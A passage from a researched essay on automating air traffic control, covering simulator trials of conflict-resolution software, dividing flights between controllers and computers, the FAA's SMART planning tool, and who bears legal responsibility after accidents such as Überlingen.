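Controllers did not always reroute aircraft around storms well. When storms were growing and arrivals were heaviest, aircraft spent 325 minutes in bad weather, compared with 664 minutes without rerouting. The controllers had a poor forecast, which assumed that each storm would keep its shape and move in a straight line, while the simulated storms changed every six minutes. NASA's software used the same forecast, so it is not clear that a computer would have done better.

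The longer sessions also revealed problems that a half-hour trial could have missed. Twenty of the 42 losses of separation happened in the third hour, against ten in the first and twelve in the second. After the third hour, participants rated the operation uncontrollable about a quarter of the time, up from about 16 per cent earlier. Fatigue may have contributed, although traffic was also heavier than in the first hour. Thirteen of the losses happened in the first ten or last three minutes of somebody's shift. Those minutes make up 22 per cent of an hour, so about nine losses would have fallen there by chance. With such small numbers, this is only weak evidence that handovers were risky.

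The researchers also asked participants who had felt they had few or only some tasks which ones they would like to take back. They asked this 33 times, and participants named at least one task 17 times. Thirteen of those 17 answers included approving climbs and descents, eight included solving short-term conflicts, and only four included solving conflicts further ahead. Controllers therefore most wanted to take back some of the decisions they would have the least time to make.

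Participants with too much to do wanted the computer to do more. In 12 of their 13 answers, they wanted it to put aircraft back on a route after a TSAFE turn. TSAFE gave an aircraft a new heading but no path to its destination, so a controller had to build one. The automation had created this task at a bad time, just after the planning program had failed to prevent a conflict.

The software did not fail completely in these runs, so they do not show whether a controller could have taken over a sector with 62 aircraft. Both trials also took place at the research centre that had developed the software, but Prevot and colleagues reported its failures in detail, and those details are more useful than their overall conclusion.

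### Advice that matches the controller's own solution

In Homola's trial, people could choose when to ask the software for advice. If software offers advice unasked, controllers may reject good solutions because they would have solved the conflict differently. For example, one controller might turn the rear aircraft, while another might have the front one climb.

Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested whether controllers would be more willing to accept advice that resembled their own way of working. They recorded how controllers solved conflicts in a simulator, and later gave them disguised versions of the same conflicts, along with advice that seemed to come from a computer. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', but still rejected some of them.

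These rejections have at least two possible explanations. The controllers may have been inconsistent, since a conflict often has several good solutions and a person may choose a different one on another day. In that case, even software that copied a controller's habits perfectly would sometimes suggest a solution he did not want. Or the controllers may have distrusted the advice because they thought a computer had produced it. Engineers would then do better to show how the advice was produced, or let controllers gain experience with it. Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by labelling the same advice as a computer's in some cases and a colleague's in others.

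If a controller tends to overlook slow climbs, software that imitates him may overlook them too. He would accept its advice easily, but it would be of little use for checking his work, which is what the psychologists of 1951 most wanted from a machine. Advice that matches the controller's own methods may help most when software is new, as long as engineers never choose a more familiar solution over a safer one.

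### Dividing traffic by task, by conflict or by flight

De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) write in *Flight-Based Control Allocation* that controllers most need familiar advice when they have to approve every solution. They call this a serial arrangement, because the controller and the computer work on the same problem one after the other. Checking the computer's solution can take the controller longer than finding one alone. They prefer a parallel arrangement, in which the computer has full control of some flights and the controller of the others.

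| Division | Example | What the software does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By task | Homola's runs with advice | Advises on every conflict | The controller has to repeat the analysis or approve without checking |
| By conflict | The trial by Prevot and colleagues | Acts alone on conflicts it can solve within set limits | Both may try to solve the same conflict |
| By flight | The trials by de Rooij and colleagues | Acts alone on its own flights | One party's flight may conflict with the other's |

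When the computer controls some flights entirely, the controller still does every part of the job for the others, from finding conflicts to sending instructions, and so stays in practice. It is also clear who is directing each aircraft. But somebody has to deal with conflicts between a flight under the computer's control and one under the controller's.

These mixed conflicts can remove much of the benefit. In a sector with 20 aircraft, ten under the computer's control and ten under the controller's, there are 190 pairs. The computer has both aircraft in 45 of them, the controller has both in another 45, and the remaining 100 are mixed. If the controller has to solve all mixed conflicts, he is responsible for 145 pairs, so handing over half of the flights relieves him of less than a quarter of the pairs. The benefit is larger if the computer has flights that rarely come near the controller's.

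### Which flights controllers gave to the computer

De Rooij and colleagues tried this arrangement with six controllers from the Maastricht centre, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. Each worked the same 90 minutes of simulated traffic, with 15 to 30 aircraft at a time. The computer separated its own flights by changing their heights, never by turning them. The controller had to solve every conflict between a computer-controlled flight and one of their own, because the software had no information about the controller's plans.

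The screen suggested whether the controller or the computer should handle each flight, and the suggestions followed a different pattern for each controller. One pattern gave the computer all the flights in one of two sectors, and another gave it flights that had to change height by more than 2,000 feet. Controllers could ignore the suggestions and move any flight to or from the computer at any time. The software acted alone, but only on flights the controller had given it.

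Almost all the controllers ignored the suggestions, but they still gave the computer most of the traffic, keeping flights under manual control for only 23 per cent of total flight time. This is surprising, because they had reported very low trust in the software after ten minutes of training. By the end they considered the arrangement acceptable. Perhaps experience reassured them, but it is also easy to take risks in a simulator, and they could always take a flight back.

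One controller, who had left nearly all the traffic to the computer, began redirecting flights by hand after about an hour, calling it a "test of the automation". De Rooij and colleagues suspected that he was bored. Giving the computer whole flights keeps a controller active only if enough flights are left for the controller to handle.

Another controller largely followed the suggestion to automate one sector. When his own flights crossed into it, he handed them over to the automation too, because he found a single manual flight among automated ones hard to handle. But most of the six controllers rejected dividing the work by sector and preferred a division that took account of which flights would affect each other.

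### A better way to choose the flights

Gijs de Rooij, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, developed this idea in his dissertation. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) describes an experiment in which Maastricht controllers saw real traffic with one extra flight added and rated how complex that flight was. They largely agreed on which flights were very easy or very difficult, but differed over those in between. The ratings depended mostly on how a flight might interact with others. Software may therefore be able to pick out suitable flights without copying each controller's preferences, and the division of flights would then not have to change every time another controller takes over.

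In the final experiment, fourteen Maastricht controllers tried two ways of sharing the traffic over Belgium and Luxembourg with the computer. Both gave the computer about half the flights, and this time the controllers could not change the division.

The first method assigned flights by route. The computer took flights passing through that had to change height by less than 5,000 feet, as well as arrivals and departures at Amsterdam. Together these made up 51 per cent of the traffic. De Rooij had to define easy flights this broadly because only 14 per cent of them needed no change of height. Giving the computer only those would have saved the controllers little work, because they need hardly any attention.

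The second method assigned flights according to how they would interact. A fast simulation first predicted where every flight would go if nobody acted to prevent conflicts. From each point, it checked up to eight minutes ahead for pairs that would come within about ten miles of each other, twice the minimum distance. Both flights in such a pair then went together to either the computer or the controller. For example, if a flight climbing out of London was going to pass close beneath one bound for Paris, whichever had the pair could choose which flight to move.

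The controllers preferred the second method, and it made the traffic slightly more efficient. Mixed conflicts remained a problem, partly because of differences between the controllers and the computer. De Rooij concluded that the computer should be able to give all the instructions a controller can. It should also follow the same agreements with neighbouring centres, such as those on the height at which flights must cross a boundary. Otherwise the computer may send an aircraft somewhere the controller does not expect.

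These results are promising, but they probably show the second method at its best, because the division was worked out in advance for known traffic. In a real sector, a storm or a late departure could create new interactions after the computer had taken a flight. If the division then changes, somebody has to decide when to transfer the flight, and the controller may receive it just as it becomes difficult. The fixed division also removed a choice that the six earlier controllers had used freely.

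### From trials to control rooms

The Maastricht centre plans a similar division. Its ARGOS project would give "basic" flights to a computer and leave complex ones to controllers. Basic flights need little attention, such as aircraft passing through at high altitude. The computer would handle these flights itself rather than only advise controllers. The centre hopes this will let its controllers handle larger or busier sectors. Adam Tisza, who works there, co-wrote the 2024 study, so the research was closely connected to the centre's plans.

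ARGOS was still under development when de Rooij finished his dissertation in 2025. The plan avoids one problem with AERA, because controllers would keep separating aircraft every day. But they would lose the easy flights that give them a rest and give trainees something to learn on. If the computer failed, each controller would suddenly have to direct all the computer's flights as well as their own difficult ones. In 2024, legal and certification rules still prevented centres from letting software decide and act by itself, and de Rooij and colleagues expected controllers to use the new programs for advice at first.

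Britain's Project Bluebird began in 2021 as a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its researchers set out to build a digital copy of British airspace in which they could train and test AI agents as controllers. The planned last step was a shadow trial with live traffic, in which an agent receives information about real flights and chooses what it would do while human controllers direct the aircraft. Because nobody acts on the agent's choices, it has less authority than an adviser.

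A shadow trial is safe, but it can test only one decision at a time. Suppose the agent would send an aircraft down to 30,000 feet and the controller keeps it at 32,000. The real traffic then follows the controller's plan, so researchers cannot use it to see whether the agent's plan would have worked. They have to continue the agent's version in the digital copy, and their conclusions depend on how accurately the copy reproduces the behaviour of pilots, aircraft and weather.

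Managers of American controllers already receive advice from AI about the flow of traffic, but not about the separation of individual aircraft. The FAA introduced SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) at three Washington-area airports on 21 September 2026. It combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where there will be too much traffic. The FAA said SMART would "identify potential conflicts before they occur" (Graham, 2026, *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*), but its recommendations are about schedules and routes.

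The software's output goes through several people before it affects an aircraft. According to Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre passes them to the facilities concerned, whose managers decide whether to act on them. There is time for these approvals because planners work well ahead of the traffic, but there would not be if a conflict were three minutes away.

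On 10 November the FAA announced it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 American en route centres. It said the tool had helped reroute 180 flights around Washington, saving each an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, and the figures do not show how many planners would have rerouted without it. More than two dozen members of Congress had called for a pause in the Washington rollout. In October they asked the FAA how it had tested SMART for safety and trained staff to use it, and the FAA did not answer those questions in its November announcement.

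## Who answers for a decision that a person and a computer share?

A manager who accepts one of SMART's recommendations has formally made a decision, although he did not work it out himself and may be unable to check it. If the decision goes wrong, it helps to distinguish his authority to act, his ability to act well and his liability. Authority is the right to choose an action or refuse it. Ability depends on his time, information and skill. Liability means that a court, an employer or the people harmed can hold him to account.

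A controller working by hand usually chooses an aircraft's height, can see the traffic, and answers for mistakes. Automation can separate these three, because engineers may move the work to a computer while the rules leave authority and liability with the person.

Suppose software solves the conflicts in a busy sector, and a controller has to approve each solution before it goes to the pilot. The software proposes one every twenty seconds, or 180 an hour, and a proper check takes 45 seconds. Even if he did nothing else, he could check only 80 an hour, so he has to approve the other 100 on trust. He could reject those, but he would have 100 conflicts to solve himself. One day an unchecked solution sends an aircraft down through the path of another that the software has missed, and the log shows that he approved the solution.

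The controller formally had the final say and has to answer for each decision, but the software determined the outcome in more than half of the cases. If the centre let in fewer aircraft, so that the software proposed only 60 solutions an hour, he could check them all in 45 minutes. The value of his approval therefore depends largely on whoever sets the traffic limit, and that person never issues a clearance.

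The international rules on TCAS avoid this mismatch, because a controller who loses authority over an aircraft's manoeuvre also loses responsibility for its separation.

### The convictions after Überlingen

In the Überlingen collision of 2002, one crew followed a lone Zurich controller and the other followed TCAS. In August 2006 Swiss prosecutors charged eight employees of Skyguide, the company that ran the Zurich centre, with negligent manslaughter and negligent disruption of public transport. The eight included managers, technical staff and the controller who had been resting when the aircraft collided. Swissinfo's *Charges brought against Skyguide staff* (2006) reports that the prosecutor asked for suspended sentences of six to fifteen months, and that all eight denied responsibility.

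On 4 September 2007 the district court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four of the eight defendants. Three managers received twelve-month suspended sentences. The fourth defendant had been in charge of the maintenance work that night, according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007), and received a fine of 13,500 Swiss francs. The court acquitted the other four, including the resting controller.

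The managers were convicted for leaving one person in charge of the airspace. The judge said they were responsible for having at least two controllers on duty at all times, and that any one of the managers could have averted the collision by stopping the second controller from taking his break (AVweb, *Four Managers at Swiss ATC Facility Convicted of Manslaughter*). According to The Independent, the court described conditions at Skyguide as a "climate of negligence".

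The managers had blamed the controllers for unprofessional conduct. According to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*, the judge, Rainer Hohler, replied that "none of the accused can excuse themselves" by arguing that somebody else could have prevented the disaster. None of the convicted managers was working that night or gave an instruction to either aircraft. The court held them liable for making it harder for the controller to do his job well.

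In July 2006 a court in Constance ruled in a civil case that Germany had to compensate Bashkirian Airlines, which had lost the Tupolev. Germany had asked Skyguide to control the part of its airspace where the collision happened, but the court found that the state had never effectively transferred the sovereign task of securing it, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). The state was therefore liable because it still had legal authority over the airspace, even though it had nobody in the Zurich control room.

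### The moral crumple zone

These rulings do not fit easily with a well-known account of what happens after accidents with automation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone with limited control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (Elish, quoted by EPIC, a network of ethnographers). Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in one of Uber's self-driving cars.

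The law can help to put people in the position of taking the blame for a computer's failures, as it does with airline pilots. An autopilot and other computers control a modern airliner for most of a flight, but American regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout, as Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out. The article calls people in this position "largely totemic humans", whose main role becomes absorbing blame.

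After the Überlingen collision, the managers tried to blame the controllers, much as Elish's account would predict, but the court rejected this. It convicted people who were less directly involved and acquitted the controller who had been resting. The verdict suggests that blame does not have to fall on the person closest to the accident.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because no criminal court ever had to decide how much of the blame belonged to the controller on duty, the person nearest to the decision. A Russian man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004, before prosecutors brought any charges. The acquittal of his colleague, who was away from the desk, gives little idea of how a court would have judged the controller on duty.

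The case also differs from the ones Elish has in mind because the controller chose the fatal descent himself, without a computer proposing it. Other people's decisions had left him without a colleague, a working visual warning or a direct telephone line. Blaming him alone would have done more to protect Skyguide's staffing and maintenance practices than to protect any machine. Elish's idea still applies if the "system" includes the organisation around the technology, but it then becomes a broader claim about employers and their staff.

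Her argument also leaves open the difficult question of how much control a person needs before it is fair to blame him. Almost everyone who works with a computer has limited control over it, and some of them are careless. A controller who has plenty of time but approves a solution without looking at it deserves some of the blame. The controller who gets 180 solutions an hour deserves much less, but their approvals look the same in the log. A court can easily see that a colleague was missing, but to see that an approval meant little, it would need to know how many others the controller had to give in the same hour.

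### Who should have the final say

In a paper for its 2025 conference, the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA, 2025) asked what liability and skills controllers will have when they are "recommended, or even compelled to obey the machine's orders". The question links liability to "just culture", the aviation principle that employers should not punish staff for honest mistakes, so that people will report them. A controller who expects to be blamed for the computer's mistakes has a reason not to report them.

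IFATCA's question has two consistent answers. A controller could keep the authority to refuse, with enough time and information to use it, and remain liable for his choice. Or he could have a duty to obey, as pilots generally do with TCAS, and not be liable for obeying. It would be unfair to require him to obey and also hold him liable for the result. Giving him a formal right to refuse but no time to use it would be almost as unfair.

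IFATCA wants automation to safeguard the "central role" of controllers, and it has reviewed its own policies because machine learning seems to be changing controllers' work and training. In *The future of Air Traffic Management*, it rejects the common belief that controllers oppose all change, arguing that they deal with changes nearly every week.

The American controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), says people should remain responsible for separating aircraft. "Humans will separate airplanes," its president, Nick Daniels, said in April 2026. "Humans will be responsible for human lives." He did not reject planning software, and noted that controllers had never had a system to help them manage the airspace before the day begins (*FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* reports these remarks). Two pilots' organisations, the European Cockpit Association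 and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, take a similar position. According to de Vos (2026), they want AI used only as a support tool, with command, accountability and final decisions left to people.

European providers of air traffic control have agreed to less than this. Many of them belong to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that runs Europe's air traffic research. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap* describes three roles for a person as automation increases:

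| Role | What the automation does | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced decision-maker | Shows all the feasible options | Every action |
| Director | Works out the best solution | Whether to accept or improve it |
| Supervisor | Handles the tasks or aircraft he gives it | Which ones to give it, and when to override it |

The director "has the final say, while automation performs all the calculations". The controller with 180 solutions an hour is in this position, and the roadmap's description does not limit how often the software may require a decision. The supervisor has the final say over which aircraft the computer will control, as the Maastricht controllers did in their first trial, and then leaves the individual decisions to the computer.

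Controllers, pilots and providers can therefore all say that a person decides, yet disagree about what that person decides. NATCA's formula is the clearest because it names a task. It would not allow a person merely to supervise separation, but it would allow a computer to strongly influence which aircraft arrive in a sector and when.

### What European rules require of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people who oversee high-risk systems have both the ability and the authority to do so. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to intervene or stop the system.

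A button marked "reject" would give a controller only part of the oversight he needs. If he has 20 seconds to act on a solution that takes 45 seconds to check, he can override the software but can hardly interpret its output. Stopping the software isn't safe either, because the aircraft keep flying.

The Act applies these duties to aviation indirectly. Article 108 requires the EU to take them into account when it makes rules under its aviation safety law, and the EU's aviation agency, EASA, drafts those rules. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. In a September 2026 paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) still presented this document as a notice of proposed amendment, alongside a proposed third issue of its AI guidance.

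Under the proposal, the evidence a developer must provide would depend partly on how much authority the AI system has and how seriously a failure could affect safety. The framework also covers human oversight, explanations of the system's output and the expertise that companies and regulators need. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that a second proposal will link this general framework to existing aviation regulations. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gives 2026 as the date for the second proposal.

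The first proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, but not EASA's most autonomous class. European rules on AI therefore describe well what effective oversight would involve, but control centres do not yet have finished, binding AI specifications that turn that description into tests.

In an EASA survey of aviation professionals, a strong majority wanted robust regulation and supervision of AI. Respondents rated their acceptance of eight imagined uses of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of them. Their worries included accountability and the loss of human skills. Losing those skills would gradually make any right to override the computer less useful.

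### What the FAA is buying

Most of the American modernisation programme replaces old equipment. The Department of Transportation plans to install 27,000 radios, 612 radars and 450 voice switches by the end of 2028. Congress provided $12.5 billion in 2025, but the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told lawmakers in September 2026 that the first phase alone would cost about $16 billion (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). The agency has since asked for another $30 billion to finish the work, according to FedScoop.

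The FAA's main AI purchase is a twelve-year, $875 million contract, awarded to Air Space Intelligence in June 2026. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the two connected systems that the contract covers. SMART is the planning tool already in use, and Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) is to become the main system of the national command centre. Neither would issue clearances. The table compares them with a new display for airport towers, which doesn't need AI.

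| System | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | Predicts congestion and recommends routes and departure times | Managers at each facility, after FAA specialists have reviewed the recommendation |
| FMDS | Compares expected traffic with capacity and models short detours around storms | Managers at the command centre |
| Surface Awareness Initiative | Shows aircraft and vehicles on the ground at an airport | Tower controllers |

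SMART works much further ahead than a controller does. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in April that it could flag problems up to 45 days in advance and suggest moving individual flights by a few minutes, according to Quartz (2026). The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a "planning layer" and says that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

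That division is clear, but it can leave a controller answering for a problem that began with the software. Suppose SMART predicts that a storm will miss a sector, and a manager accepts its advice to send more flights that way. The storm hits the sector, which normally takes 18 aircraft but now has 25, and several pilots ask to turn. The controller is responsible for separating all 25 aircraft, even though he had no part in the recommendation and may never have heard of it.

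The manager's own judgement may not be much protection, because he bases it on a picture that the software also supplies. Air Space Intelligence already sells a similar tool to airlines. At Alaska Airlines it suggests routes and dispatchers choose among them, and managers there insist that it is only an aid. But the company's head, Phillip Buckendorf, said that after ten or twenty years of working from static displays, users now "make a decision against a predictive picture" (quoted in Rose (2026), *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*). A dispatcher can easily reject a suggested route, but needs information from another source to notice that the prediction behind it is wrong.

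American officials have denied that they want to replace controllers. Asked in April whether he would have AI manage the airspace instead, Duffy answered "hell no". In September he said that AI would provide information and would be introduced in "a slow roll into the airspace".

The rollout has been faster than that phrase suggests. The FAA announced SMART's nationwide extension only 50 days after its launch around Washington. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that lawmakers had asked about a planned 90-day evaluation period and the standards SMART would have to meet before national use. If that period began at launch, the FAA announced the expansion 40 days before it was due to end.

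The lawmakers' letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), raised a more practical problem. Several sources had told its signatories that front-line safety staff learned of the launch a few days beforehand or not at all. NATCA says the FAA did not consult it on the tool's design, testing or introduction, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). The FAA answers that its specialists validate the recommendations and controllers keep the final say. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that one critic, Representative Don Beyer, said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries.

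None of this shows that SMART is unsafe. But people are less able to use their final say well if they have had no time to learn when the software tends to be wrong.

### Too few controllers

The FAA is introducing these tools during a severe staff shortage. NATCA told the Senate in late 2025 that the system was 3,800 fully certified controllers short of the FAA's target. Rogelberg, in *FAA has hired 2,000 air traffic controllers*, still put the gap at more than 3,000 in 2026. Niles's *Union Says Peak Controller Hiring Will Continue* reports about 11,000 certified controllers at work, so the workforce is between a fifth and a quarter below the target. NATCA also disputes the target in a recent FAA staffing report, calling it inaccurate and saying the union had no part in preparing it.

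The FAA hired 2,235 trainees in the 2026 fiscal year, a record according to *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* (Ryan, 2026). Trainees take a long time to qualify, so they do little to ease the shortage at first, and experienced controllers have to help train them. The agency's hiring plan relies partly on simulators, which the FAA says can shorten training by up to 27 per cent. *One of the highest-stress occupations* (John, 2026) notes that the agency can recruit only American citizens, while its competitors from Australia to Qatar hire abroad. Meanwhile, existing staff work more overtime, which members of Congress complained about in a February 2026 letter (Office of Rep. Jayapal, 2026).

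A shortage like this makes automation more attractive, as the strike of 1981 did. The tools the FAA is buying can help only indirectly. If SMART spreads flights more evenly over the day, fewer sectors will be overloaded at the busiest times, but each open sector will still need somebody to separate the aircraft in it. Software that separated aircraft by itself could save far more labour, but both Duffy and NATCA say people will keep that task. Their agreement may be harder to maintain if hiring continues to fall short and traffic grows.

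The shortage also weakens the human check that officials offer as reassurance. A controller on his sixth day of work in a week can still reject a computer's advice, but he is less likely than a rested one to notice when he should. Managers may also be tempted to treat new software as a reason to staff a position with one person instead of two. The court in Bülach convicted managers for a decision about staffing, and the lone controller's final say would not have been a defence, though Swiss judgments do not bind American courts.
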